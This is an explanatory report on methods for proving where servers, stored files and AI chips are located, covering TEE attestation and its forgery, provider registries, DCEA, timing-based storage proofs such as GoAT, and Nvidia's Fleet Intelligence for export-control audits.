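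A buyer may instead be dealing with an unknown host, such as a small company that rents space in someone else's building or a person who owns one server. Some blockchain networks had been designed to let anyone with a valid attestation join, regardless of who they were. WireTap describes using a forged report to join the test network of one of them, Secret, and receiving a secret that the network's machines share. The paper advises such networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further controls on who could join or added them.

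Having several operators run the same calculation lets one honest operator expose a wrong answer, but it doesn't help keep the weights secret, because any operator that holds them could leak them. A developer that runs its model with several neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, should therefore ask about the physical security of the weakest one. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility or accepting only specific processors known to be in one, which is the idea behind Proof of Cloud.

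When the operator is the suspected party, as when a regulator wants to check a developer's claims about its own data centre, the operator already has physical access to the machines. It employs the guards, can take as long as it likes, and can practise on spare machines. A company that owns thousands of AI chips can easily afford the attack equipment, which costs less than $1,000. An attestation from such an operator may still reveal honest mistakes, but on current hardware it is weak evidence against deliberate concealment unless the regulator has independent reason to believe nobody has tampered with the machines, such as inspectors on site or seals that the operator cannot replace.

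## Proof of Cloud and other ways to add a place to attestation

A verifier who knows that a server is in a guarded data centre has much less reason to fear a forged attestation, but ordinary attestation reports don't include that information. Engineers have been trying to add it for more than a decade. Their first approach was to store a location in the server itself.

### Location tags in server hardware

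*Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya et al., 2015) describes a working example that NIST built with Intel and two security companies. Clouds automatically move work to whichever servers are free, sometimes in another country with different data laws, so the example was designed to keep each customer's virtual machines on servers with an approved location tag.

The organisation that sets up the servers chooses what the tags contain, such as a country, a state and a security classification. Someone first has to go to each server and switch on its security features. The organisation then writes the tag to the permanent memory of the server's TPM. Whenever the server starts, it adds the tag to the TPM's registers, next to the hashes of its firmware and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A central checking service sends a nonce, and the TPM signs it together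 with the registers. The service compares the result with the values it recorded when the server was set up, and can repeat the check every few minutes.

Management software enforces the rules. In one demonstration on three Dell servers, a rule let virtual machines move only between trusted servers tagged "USA" and "MD", for Maryland. If a user tried to move one anywhere else, the software blocked the move and showed an error.

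The check compares the tag with the location the installer recorded at the start, so it can detect that someone changed the tag but not that someone moved the server. If a technician tagged a server "Maryland" and the owner later shipped it to Singapore, the TPM would still sign "Maryland" and the check would still pass. A tag that was wrong from the start would also pass.

Bartock and colleagues describe this as confirming the location of the host, which seems too strong. The tags protect well against a scheduling program sending a workload to the wrong region, which is the problem the project was meant to solve, but they offer little assurance to a verifier who doesn't trust the installer.

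### Replacing the tag with a sensor

A server could instead measure its own position. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith et al., 2026) proposes equipping machines with a satellite-positioning receiver, a mobile-network modem or both. The TPM signs a hash of the reading together with a nonce, the time and a hash of the program that collected it. Because one signature covers all of this, nobody can move the location from one machine's report to another's. One intended use is to release decryption keys or model weights only to machines inside an approved area. A machine can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is inside the area without revealing its coordinates.

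The main limitation, which the draft acknowledges, is that a TPM will sign whatever position the sensor reports, even a false one. The draft forbids implementers from relying on the TPM's signature alone as evidence of location, and it ranks evidence by how hard it is to fake. A single unauthenticated satellite fix counts as low trust. The highest level requires authenticated satellite signals, separate confirmation from a mobile operator, and checks for anomalies such as sudden jumps in position.

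A data centre's operator can fake a position most easily because it controls the antenna's surroundings. Confirmation from a mobile operator helps because an outside company signs it, but Krishnan and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence, since someone could compromise or coerce the mobile operator. For large sites, the draft suggests that a few machines with sensors could serve a whole cluster. It leaves how to tie the other servers to those machines for future work, so for now the signed position is only that of the machine with the sensor.

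An earlier version, Krishnan (2025), also included a regular check that nobody had removed or swapped the sensors. It noted that the check was feasible only where an enterprise owns and manages the hardware, which excludes most cloud customers.

The proposal is a long way from being a standard. Its backers first wrote it for one working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, then replaced it with a draft for the group that handles attestation. In slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, they asked that group to adopt the draft. The version of 13 June 2026 was still an individual draft, meaning no group had adopted it, and it expires on 15 December 2026 unless they renew it.

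### Asking the provider to vouch for the machine

Rezabek and colleagues' protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), relies on the data-centre operator to certify which machines are its own, and uses no sensors. Most of the researchers work at Flashbots, a blockchain company that runs services on rented confidential machines. They revised the paper in March 2026.

Chip makers leave physical security to the data centre, but an attestation report doesn't show that the server is in one. DCEA combines two sources of trust to close this gap. Intel vouches for the processor, as in ordinary attestation. The cloud provider vouches for the TPM by signing a certificate for its endorsement key, a permanent key unique to that TPM. In effect, the provider is certifying that the TPM is in one of its data centres. The TPM signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which a verifier can trace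 back to the endorsement key.

The difficult part is showing that both sets of evidence come from the same machine. Suppose a dishonest company runs a confidential virtual machine on its own Intel server, where it can tamper with the hardware, and also rents an untampered server from a cloud provider. When a customer asks for evidence, the company supplies the Intel report from its own server and forwards the TPM request to the rented one. Both signatures are genuine and cover the customer's nonce. Rezabek and colleagues call this relay a "mix-and-match" attack.

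### Matching the two reports

Their first defence is to compare what the two reports record about the software. As a confidential virtual machine starts, its virtual TPM (a software version of the chip) and Intel's TDX both record hashes of its firmware, settings and kernel. The two systems group these hashes differently. For example, registers 2 to 5 of the virtual TPM correspond to a single TDX register for the kernel and boot settings. A program inside the virtual machine may therefore have to rebuild the values from the TPM's log before comparing them. If the two records don't match, the verifier rejects the evidence.

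Matching values prove less, because two servers with identical software produce the same values. Rezabek and colleagues say the values can be used to check the software but not to identify the machine. To connect the two reports, the confidential machine includes a hash of the TPM's public attestation key in its own Intel-signed report. The verifier then accepts TPM evidence only if its signature can be verified with that key.

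How much this connection proves depends on who runs the host, the software underneath the virtual machine. In an ordinary managed cloud, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM and issues the certificates. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker in this setting because it depends on the provider's integrity. It doesn't count the relay as a threat here because it assumes the provider's software won't take part in it.

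The other arrangement is bare metal, where a tenant rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor. The tenant may then be the attacker, so DCEA uses the server's physical TPM and Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, which hashes the host software as it starts. The hashes go into two further TPM registers, and the attestation key works only if those registers contain approved values. A tenant who altered the virtual TPM to sign false measurements would change the hashes and could no longer use the key.

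This protects the key from modified software, but the relay still seems possible in one way. The confidential machine relies on its host to identify which TPM key to name in its report. In the mix-and-match attack, the attacker controls that host and could supply the rented server's key. The rented server's TPM would still sign, because that server started with approved software. The defence therefore appears to depend on the approved software rejecting requests made on behalf of a virtual machine on another computer, so it matters a great deal which software the verifier approves.

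Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, an essay on the same protocol, adds a time limit on replies so that long relays become noticeable. A short relay would be hard to notice, because a signal can travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back in about 0.01 seconds. In the paper's measurements, producing a signed report takes much longer, about 0.3 seconds on the virtual TPM and about 0.55 seconds, with considerable variation, on a hardware TPM.

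### What the proof covers

The paper includes a formal proof in the universal composability framework. Such a proof describes an ideal system that is secure by definition, then shows that no outside observer could tell the real protocol from the ideal one. Here, the ideal system is an imaginary TEE with one extra instruction, which returns a proof of location. The theorem states that an ordinary TEE running DCEA is equivalent to this ideal TEE, even when an attacker controls all the host software. One step of the proof uses a method of transforming signatures that the underlying framework presents as a conjecture.

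"Location" has a narrow meaning in this theorem. If a verifier accepts the evidence, the confidential machine runs on the same physical platform that produced the TPM report. Only the provider's certificate links that platform to a city or building, and the proof assumes that the certificate is true.

The proof also assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, a serious omission after TEE.fail. An attacker with an extracted Intel key could forge a report containing the hash of any TPM key, including the key of a server they rent.

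### The Google Cloud prototype

Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud, the only provider they found that fully supported both the managed and the bare-metal arrangement. AWS did not offer TDX. Microsoft's Azure offered it only on managed machines, where an extra layer of software between the hypervisor and the virtual machine makes it harder to match the measurements. AMD's chips lack the registers that record software loaded after launch. Arm's design has them, but the team knew of no server on the market that used that design.

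They timed each step 500 times. On a managed Google machine, the Intel report took about 0.05 seconds and comparing the measurements took about 0.2. Adding 0.3 seconds for the virtual TPM gives roughly 0.6 seconds, the paper's figure for the whole protocol. The stronger arrangement is slower, because an Intel report from the team's own bare-metal server took about 1.1 seconds. With a hardware TPM, the steps add up to about 1.85 seconds, or 1.3 if the two reports run in parallel. Either delay is acceptable for a check at the start of a session.

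The method is therefore fast enough, but providers would have to issue the certificates, give customers access to the TPM and support measured startup of the host. Flashbots expects some to be reluctant because this adds work and exposes system details they prefer to keep private.

### Lists of known machines

A provider can also publish or sign a list of its machines. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*).

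Each processor has a permanent number, and each assembled server generates an identifier when it first starts. The provider records the processor numbers as the hardware arrives. Intel signs a document that ties the server's identifier to its processors, and the provider signs an endorsement stating that it owns the server. The identifier appears in every attestation report from that server. A verifier looks for an endorsement with the same identifier and rejects the report if there is none.

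Google offers something similar. According to Flashbots, it now publishes a registry of hosts for confidential machines that use TDX. Each Intel report comes with a certificate containing an identifier for the server, and anyone can look up whether that identifier belongs to Google. Flashbots had earlier considered such lists in *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025), which said the main challenge was having to trust the provider's list.

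*Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same main title as the Flashbots essay, compares POE with DCEA. POE is simpler, but it doesn't show what host software the server is running. A rogue employee could install a modified hypervisor on an endorsed server and use it to spy on customers' virtual machines. DCEA is meant to catch that, but it requires much deeper changes to the provider's systems. *Mind the Gap* concludes that neither is enough alone, and the DCEA paper suggests using both.

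For proving location, the list may be the more useful of the two. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server can forge nearly everything in the report, but the key's certificate still carries that server's identifier, which is not on Google's list. Checking the list would also stop the mix-and-match relay, because the Intel half of the evidence comes from an unlisted machine. A model owner could add this check to the policy that controls their decryption key, so that only listed servers receive it. The check fails if someone extracts a key from a listed server, because forged reports from anywhere could then carry an approved identifier.

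Groups other than cloud providers have also started lists. zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, describes a ceremony in which alliance members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb for a shared registry. Several parties sent random challenges, checked the Intel reports and compared their results, which makes it harder for one member to invent an entry. But they did this at a conference, away from the machines. The reports could show that the hardware was genuine, but the data centre's name presumably had to come from another source.

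Phala, a company that sells confidential computing and takes part in the same effort, says its system lets anyone confirm the physical location of every node and detect hardware that has moved. A list of identifiers alone cannot detect a move, because a server keeps the same identifier wherever it is.

POE has this problem too. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a dishonest operator who removes an endorsed server from its data centre without resetting it. The server keeps its identifier and continues to pass until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. Flashbots makes the same point about a stolen server. DCEA assumes that the operator clears the keys from any machine that leaves. Each method is harder to forge than NIST's 2015 tag, but all still depend on someone keeping the record up to date.

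### Is the provider disinterested?

DCEA treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, on the economic argument that a provider has too much to lose by tampering with its own servers. This works well when a user doubts a company that rents cloud machines, since the company cannot produce a Google certificate for a server in its own office. A hospital that has its own contract with the provider may not need DCEA. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach accept that the evidence Google and Microsoft already issue is enough for such customers, though it varies between clouds and doesn't cover bare-metal servers. The new methods matter most to people with no relationship to the provider, such as the anonymous participants in blockchain markets whom Flashbots serves.

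The argument is circular if the provider is the party in doubt, because the provider signs the certificates, keeps the inventory and decides when to revoke an entry. It could certify a TPM in an undisclosed building as easily as one in Frankfurt, so a valid certificate would be very weak evidence of the TPM's location.

The economic argument is also only about tampering, and a provider can be wrong about location for other reasons. It might run a German customer's work in another country because Frankfurt is short of GPUs. That would save money, and it would be much more ordinary than deliberately attacking its own customers' servers, which would be a scandal. A provider could also simply keep careless records. So even a provider that can be fully trusted not to tamper with its servers could give unreliable evidence of where they are. Reputation is also a weak safeguard when a government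 secretly orders a provider to cooperate, because customers may never find out.

Some AI developers run their models in data centres they own, so the tenant and the provider are the same company and there is no disinterested party. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could certify hardware on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. That would be useful to a regulator, but the regulator would then depend on how well the authority had examined the building and could detect later changes.

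### Provider, building or country

Most of these methods identify a company more reliably than a place. A POE names an owner, and Google's registry shows whether a server belongs to Google. Google has data centres on several continents, so a hospital can't tell from a match whether its records are in Europe.

The owner of a server may not control the building it is in. A neocloud can own its GPUs and rent space for them in another company's data centre. An endorsement in the neocloud's name would then identify the owner of the hardware but not the company that controls physical access to it. A verifier worried about physical attacks would want to know about both companies.

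DCEA can be more specific, because the certificates for a provider's virtual TPMs often include the cloud region and zone. These are enough to identify the country, if the user trusts the provider. However, Rezabek and colleagues regard these details as information that a tenant may want to keep private. They propose checking the evidence inside the confidential machine and releasing only a yes or no, or using a zero-knowledge proof that the certificate comes from some approved provider. From that proof alone, a user would learn that the machine was in an approved provider's cloud, but not which cloud or country. The same technique could presumably prove that the region was on an approved list, if providers published the information it needs.

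Of the current proposals, only the sensor-based draft starts from coordinates, which still have to be matched to a country's laws. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who would maintain the map of legal jurisdictions and under what authority. This could matter near a disputed border, though it hardly matters for a data centre in the middle of Germany.

None of the provider-based methods measures a machine's physical location. The DCEA paper gives Canada as the location of the machines used in its TPM tests, "based on public IP". The 2025 version of the geofencing draft warns against using IP addresses as evidence of location, because a network operator can use addresses assigned to one region anywhere in the world. A verifier who needs to know the country without relying on the provider's word needs a physical measurement, such as signal travel time.

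## Timing tests for where a stored file is

The methods described so far identify a machine or its owner, while timing tests check for the file itself. A verifier asks the server for something it can only work out from the stored data and measures how long the answer takes. This evidence doesn't depend on the provider or the chip maker being honest, and a stolen attestation key doesn't weaken it.

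### Checking that a server has the file

One simple check uses a keyed hash, which is computed from the file and a secret key. Before uploading the file, the owner picks a random key and saves the resulting hash. Later the owner reveals the key and asks the server for the same hash. The drawbacks, according to *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007), are that the server has to read the whole file for every check and the owner has to save a new hash for each check it plans to make.

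A proof of retrievability needs only a small sample of the file. In Juels and Kaliski's main scheme, the owner encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it for use in the test. Encrypted blocks also look random, so the server can't tell which blocks are check blocks. The check blocks typically make up about 2% of the stored file.

Other schemes attach an authentication tag to every ordinary block. Only someone with the owner's secret key can produce a valid tag, and each tag is valid for only one block in one position. The verifier names some blocks at random, and the server combines them with their tags into a single proof. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the request and the proof are each slightly longer than 1,000 bits, however large the file, and the owner can repeat the test without limit.

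If a fraction *p* of a file's blocks is missing, a test of *c* random blocks fails to detect the loss with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*c*. With 1% missing and 300 blocks tested, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Ateniese and colleagues give the example of testing 460 blocks, which lowers the probability to below 1%. The probability hardly depends on the file's size, so testing 300 blocks works about as well for a terabyte of model weights as for a much smaller file.

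Sampling often misses small losses. A server that has lost one block out of 10,000 passes a 300-block test 97% of the time. In both papers, the owner therefore adds error-correcting data before uploading, so the owner can rebuild the file if only a few blocks are lost.

### From reply time to distance

A server that passes this test can access the file, but the file could be anywhere. Adding a time limit restricts how far away the blocks can be. The maximum distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed, because the signal has to travel there and back.

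Suppose a reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the question. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, or 1,200 kilometres in 4 milliseconds, and that distance covers the trip there and back, so the file is at most 600 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 400 kilometres. The server also spent some of the time reading the disk and computing the answer. If that took 1 millisecond, only 3 milliseconds were left for travel, and the limits fall to 450 and 300 kilometres.

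A verifier should be cautious about these deductions. A cheating provider could keep the file in fast memory, use a better processor than the verifier expected, and use the time saved to store the file farther away. Each millisecond wrongly deducted allows the file to be another 100 kilometres away by fibre. The fibre limit also assumes that the provider has no radio link, because radio waves travel through air at nearly the full speed of light. Only the 600-kilometre limit holds regardless of the provider's equipment.

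A provider can delay a reply, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the data is nearby, while a slow reply proves little because a distant file, a busy network or a deliberate delay could all cause it.

Many location methods ignore this difference and treat delay as an estimate of distance. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on locating internet hosts rather than files, describes the standard approach. The verifier first uses servers at known places to learn how delay relates to distance, then triangulates the target. This can work well if the target has no reason to interfere. *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing* describes a scheme for cloud files that treats the location of the auditor that gets the fastest reply as the data's location. A provider could defeat it by slowing its replies to every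 auditor except one.

### Experiments on cloud storage

Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011), in *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, developed a theoretical framework for checking whether a provider keeps copies of a customer's files in several data centres, as it was paid to do. They tested their model on CloudFront, Amazon's service for delivering files from sites near users, with machines across the continental United States that belonged to PlanetLab, a research network. The model accurately determined which CloudFront site was serving each machine.

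The experiment shows that timing can distinguish a provider's sites when nobody is trying to falsify the results. According to a later paper by Maram and colleagues, Benson's team fetched pieces of the file directly, which suits only small files, and left combining the method with a proof of retrievability for future work. Benson's team also assumed that the provider had ordinary network connections, even between its own data centres. That assumption may not hold for a large cloud company, which can build faster links than its customers have.

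In *Proofs of Data Residency*, the verifier first locates the server, then tests whether the whole file is on that server's local drives.

### GoAT

*GoAT* (Maram, Bentov and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for providers that may be actively cheating. It was designed with networks such as Filecoin in mind, where users pay strangers to store files. Someone who pays for three copies may want them on three continents, so that one fire or flood can't destroy them all.

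GoAT measures time with existing internet servers, which it calls anchors. An anchor has a known, fixed location and signs the current time when asked. It doesn't need to know that it is part of a test, which runs as follows:

1. The provider sends an anchor a random number and receives a signed timestamp.
2. The signature, which the provider could not have predicted, determines which blocks it has to read. The provider reads them and computes a commitment, a short value that fixes its answer before it works out the full proof.
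3. The provider sends the commitment to the same anchor, which signs it with a second timestamp.
4. The provider finishes the proof later. Anyone can then check the signatures and the proof, and confirm that the gap between the timestamps is within the limit.

The commitment shortens the time between the two timestamps. Computing the full proof in that interval would have made the location estimate up to 20 times less accurate in some cases.

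The result is a circle around the anchor, with a radius of half the permitted gap multiplied by two-thirds of the speed of light. The gap has to be long enough for an honest provider on an ordinary connection, whose signals *GoAT* assumes may travel at only two-ninths of the speed of light. A cheater might have a connection three times as fast, so every kilometre between the honest provider and the anchor adds three kilometres to the radius.

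Maram and colleagues ran the protocol every half hour on rented Amazon machines, for ten days in North Virginia and seven in London, with five anchors near each location. The radii ranged from 1,187 to 5,798 kilometres. The smallest came from an anchor 46 kilometres from the machine. That distance accounts for only 138 kilometres of the radius, and the other 1,050 or so come from a fixed allowance of 10.5 milliseconds for starting the exchange, processing messages and reading the file.

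The abstract reports radii "as low as 500km", but all ten results in the 2021 version are larger. Maram and colleagues say they chose their settings conservatively. Removing the 5-millisecond allowance for starting the exchange would reduce the smallest radius to under 700 kilometres, though an honest provider might then fail more often. With the settings they used, nine of the ten anchors produced no false rejections, and the tenth produced them in 4 of 525 intervals. The provider could retry up to 30 times in each interval, so brief congestion had little effect.

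Circles of this size can distinguish continents but usually not countries. The smallest circle around a British anchor had a radius of 1,638 kilometres and included Paris, Berlin and Madrid. A hospital that needed its records to stay in the United Kingdom could not use that result to rule out storage in France.

Larger files make the circle somewhat bigger. Reading the blocks and computing the commitment took about 1 millisecond for files of up to 16 gigabytes, and about 4 milliseconds for files of 64 and 256 gigabytes. The extra 3 milliseconds would add 300 kilometres. The largest file tested was a quarter of the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, but the time did not rise between 64 and 256 gigabytes.

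GoAT also lets the provider decide when to run each test, so a provider could bring the file in from elsewhere just beforehand. GoAT relies on the expense of doing this to deter it. Storing a terabyte on Amazon's service costs a customer at most $0.02 per half hour, whereas downloading it costs at least $20, so fetching the file for every test would lose money. This is a good argument for a stranger renting out disk space, but a much weaker one for a cloud company that moves data over its own network, and $20 would not deter anyone trying to hide where a valuable AI model is. Testing at random times would help, but it requires a network of verifiers, which GoAT was designed to avoid.

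### Provers in several places

Combining several circles doesn't prove a more exact position, because the provider could keep more than one copy of the file. Verifiers in two cities would both get quick replies if the provider kept a copy near each city, even if there were no copy where their circles overlap.

In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved that no protocol in the standard model, where verifiers rely only on messages and their timing, can securely verify a device's position if dishonest provers in several places cooperate. This is true even if the protocol requires harder calculations.

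An example in one dimension shows why. Two verifiers are 1,000 kilometres apart, and they time their messages to reach the midpoint at the same moment. A device there would combine the messages and reply to both verifiers. Suppose the midpoint is empty, but two colluding machines are each 100 kilometres from it, one on either side, and share whatever they receive. To reach each machine, the message from the farther verifier travels 100 kilometres past the midpoint, but the machine's reply to the nearer verifier travels 100 kilometres less than a reply from the midpoint would. The differences cancel out, so both verifiers receive the correct answer exactly on time.

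ERCIM News' *Position Based Quantum Cryptography* describes a setting where the opponents control all the space that honest players do not occupy. No cloud provider controls that much space, but one with data centres in many cities has more places suited to colluding machines than most provers do.

Secure positioning becomes possible again under extra assumptions. Chandran and colleagues use the bounded retrieval model, which limits how much of a long random message the dishonest machines can keep, so they can't copy all of it and pass it on. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) points out that the proofs also need a strong restriction that the adversary can't compute joint functions of its inputs. Neither restriction seems to fit a cloud provider, whose business is storing and processing data.

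Position checks can still fail when the verifier sends quantum states that nobody can copy, as in certified deletion. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010) showed in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that colluding parties can defeat these checks if they share enough entanglement, a link between quantum systems that they can set up in advance. Secure checks are possible if the parties share no entanglement, but a verifier would have difficulty confirming that.

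These results rule out proof of an exact position, but response time still limits how far away the data can be. However many machines cooperate, a question about randomly chosen blocks must reach a copy of those blocks, and the answer must come back. GoAT's security proof shows that most of the file must be inside the circle even if a cheater can put any number of devices anywhere.

To prove that a file is in a particular country, the verifier needs a reply fast enough that the circle of possible locations fits within the country's borders. Frankfurt is about 130 kilometres from the nearest foreign border, so a verifier there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds if the signal could travel at the speed of light, or 1.3 milliseconds if the verifier could assume it travelled through fibre. GoAT's reading step alone took about 1 millisecond on smaller files. The test would be easier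 in the middle of the United States, where the nearest border is much farther away.

### What a nearby copy leaves open

A regulator who doubts an AI developer also has to know what is in the file. The developer could prepare a meaningless file of the right size and pass every test while the real weights were elsewhere. Maram and colleagues note that if the provider can choose the file, it may need to store only a small seed and regenerate the rest from it. The regulator would have to check that the tested file was the model in use, perhaps by watching it being loaded and run. If the file is encrypted, the test locates only the encrypted copy, and a readable one could be running in another country.

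Even a perfect test of the right file would show only that a copy is in a particular place. GoAT's intended users want several copies, so an extra one does them no harm, but a data-residency promise may depend on there being no copy abroad. Maram and colleagues say their method is enough to check compliance with laws that require a local copy, but that checking for violations of laws against sending data abroad would also require trusted hardware. A verifier could run the same test from Singapore to look for a second copy there, but a provider hiding one could decline to answer.

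## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the location of AI chips

A timing test can also show the maximum distance a chip could be from the tester, provided the chip signs its own replies. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the results are for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

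The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but BIS has little information about a chip once it leaves the exporter. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because they depend on how much smuggling goes undetected.

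Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It gave no total for comparison, but it has sold millions, so the tool probably covers a few per cent of them at most. The announcement also didn't specify when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it applies to, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, the announcement also left open whether BIS will see the data outside audits.

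### What the tool reports

A data centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. According to Nvidia, the agent sends data on utilisation, temperature, power, errors and network connections to Nvidia's cloud service, and cannot change the server's configuration. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and charges nothing for the service. Most of the service's functions are meant to help operators find idle or failing GPUs and have little to do with export controls.

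The tool identifies a chip through attestation, which an Nvidia service checks once a day or on demand. A pass is good evidence that the attestation report came from a genuine GPU with approved firmware. However, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and can only monitor older Hopper chips such as the H100. Smugglers still seem to want older chips. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that a California business's servers, some with H100s or the still older A100s, went to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

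It is less clear how the tool establishes location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes a combination of server data and communication delay.

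Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a simpler system, in which the operator sorts machines into "compute zones". These can stand for data centres, states or countries, and a new machine has no zone until someone assigns one. *Usage*, Nvidia's manual for the agent, describes the zone as optional text that the operator can enter, overwrite or clear. Neither document describes a timing test. Nvidia may run one on its own servers, but until it explains how the test works, outsiders can't judge how strong the location evidence is.

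If the location in an audit report comes from the compute zone, it is the operator's own statement, much like the location tags in NIST's 2015 example. It would help an honest neocloud keep track of its chips, but it would be weak evidence of where a dishonest one keeps them. The attestation doesn't change this, because the GPU's signature covers its firmware and not the zone.

The operator also controls whether the agent runs at all, a criticism Rajaraman and colleagues make. Nvidia's manual includes a command to withdraw a machine from the service, intended for cases such as decommissioning. A GPU that stops reporting could still be a useful lead, but only if someone compares the reports with a list of delivered chips and asks about the missing ones.

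### From an option to a requirement

In August 2025, some policymakers were suggesting that exported chips should have kill switches. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Marketplace (2025) reported that Nvidia was also playing down smuggling, saying that building large data centres from stolen chips was not technically or economically feasible.

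Four months later Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software. It presented the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their GPU fleets, and repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that Nvidia went further and required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The November announcement extended this requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States.

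*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing suggests political pressure, since Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify that week and lawmakers wanted answers about reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. Nvidia has dropped the principle that customers decide for themselves whether to report, but it still objects to kill switches, and the agent still can't disable a GPU.

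The requirement applies only to companies that openly rent out GPUs, so a smuggler could avoid it by buying through a reseller under another name and never installing the agent. The tool could still help if the false paperwork names a neocloud as the buyer, because that neocloud would then have to account for chips it doesn't have.

### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based location verification is more demanding than reporting a zone. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its built-in key and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the time limits how far away it can be, as it does for a stored file.

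Chips are easier to locate than files in one respect, because a provider can keep copies of a file near several landmarks, while a chip's key should exist in only one chip. If two landmarks test the chip at about the same time, both replies must come from that chip, so it must be in the area where the landmarks' circles overlap.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version already exists for the H100 and suggests that BIS could periodically ask exporters or users to start a check with the nearest landmark. The check would require new or updated software on the chip, but probably no new hardware.

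The method's precision depends on the network and the distance to the nearest landmark. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, puts it at about 50 miles. Over fibre, an uncertainty of 20 miles (32 kilometres) corresponds to about 0.3 milliseconds. Achieving this would require knowing the chip's signing time and every delay in the server and network to within that margin, which seems realistic only with a nearby landmark and a good connection. Rajaraman and colleagues note that replies normally pass through the server's operating system, drivers and network card before they reach the internet, and each adds a varying delay.

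Fortunately, export enforcement usually doesn't need 20-mile accuracy. The verifier only has to decide whether the chip could be in a restricted country.

### The 2024 proposal

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by Brass and Aarne at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April 2024, argues for using delay-based methods to locate AI chips. It compares them with two alternatives. Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but signals may not reach inside a data centre and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in most urban areas, but they rely on insecure infrastructure. Delay-based methods are accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, but Brass and Aarne prefer them because they are much harder to deceive.

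In the study, Brass and Aarne wrote that finding an arbitrary chip anywhere in the world is difficult and still needs research, but that checking that a chip is not in a restricted country is easier. They thought chip companies should probably add this check as soon as possible, and estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The study illustrates the easier problem with real measurements of internet delay in a case involving Japan and China. This pair is fairly favourable because the nearest part of China is a little under 1,100 kilometres from Tokyo. If a chip replies to a Tokyo landmark within 7 milliseconds, it is at most 1,050 kilometres away, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light, so it can't be in China. A chip in Tokyo should have several milliseconds to spare, as long as it can sign quickly.

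Vietnam would be harder because Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark there would have much the same limit as one in Frankfurt, about 0.9 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily push an honest operator in Hanoi over it.

A regulator who treated every slow reply as proof of smuggling would therefore accuse many honest operators. Brass and Aarne propose using suspicious results to decide where to investigate. They also recommend a central registry of chips, their owners and their declared locations, which would let a regulator notice chips that never report.

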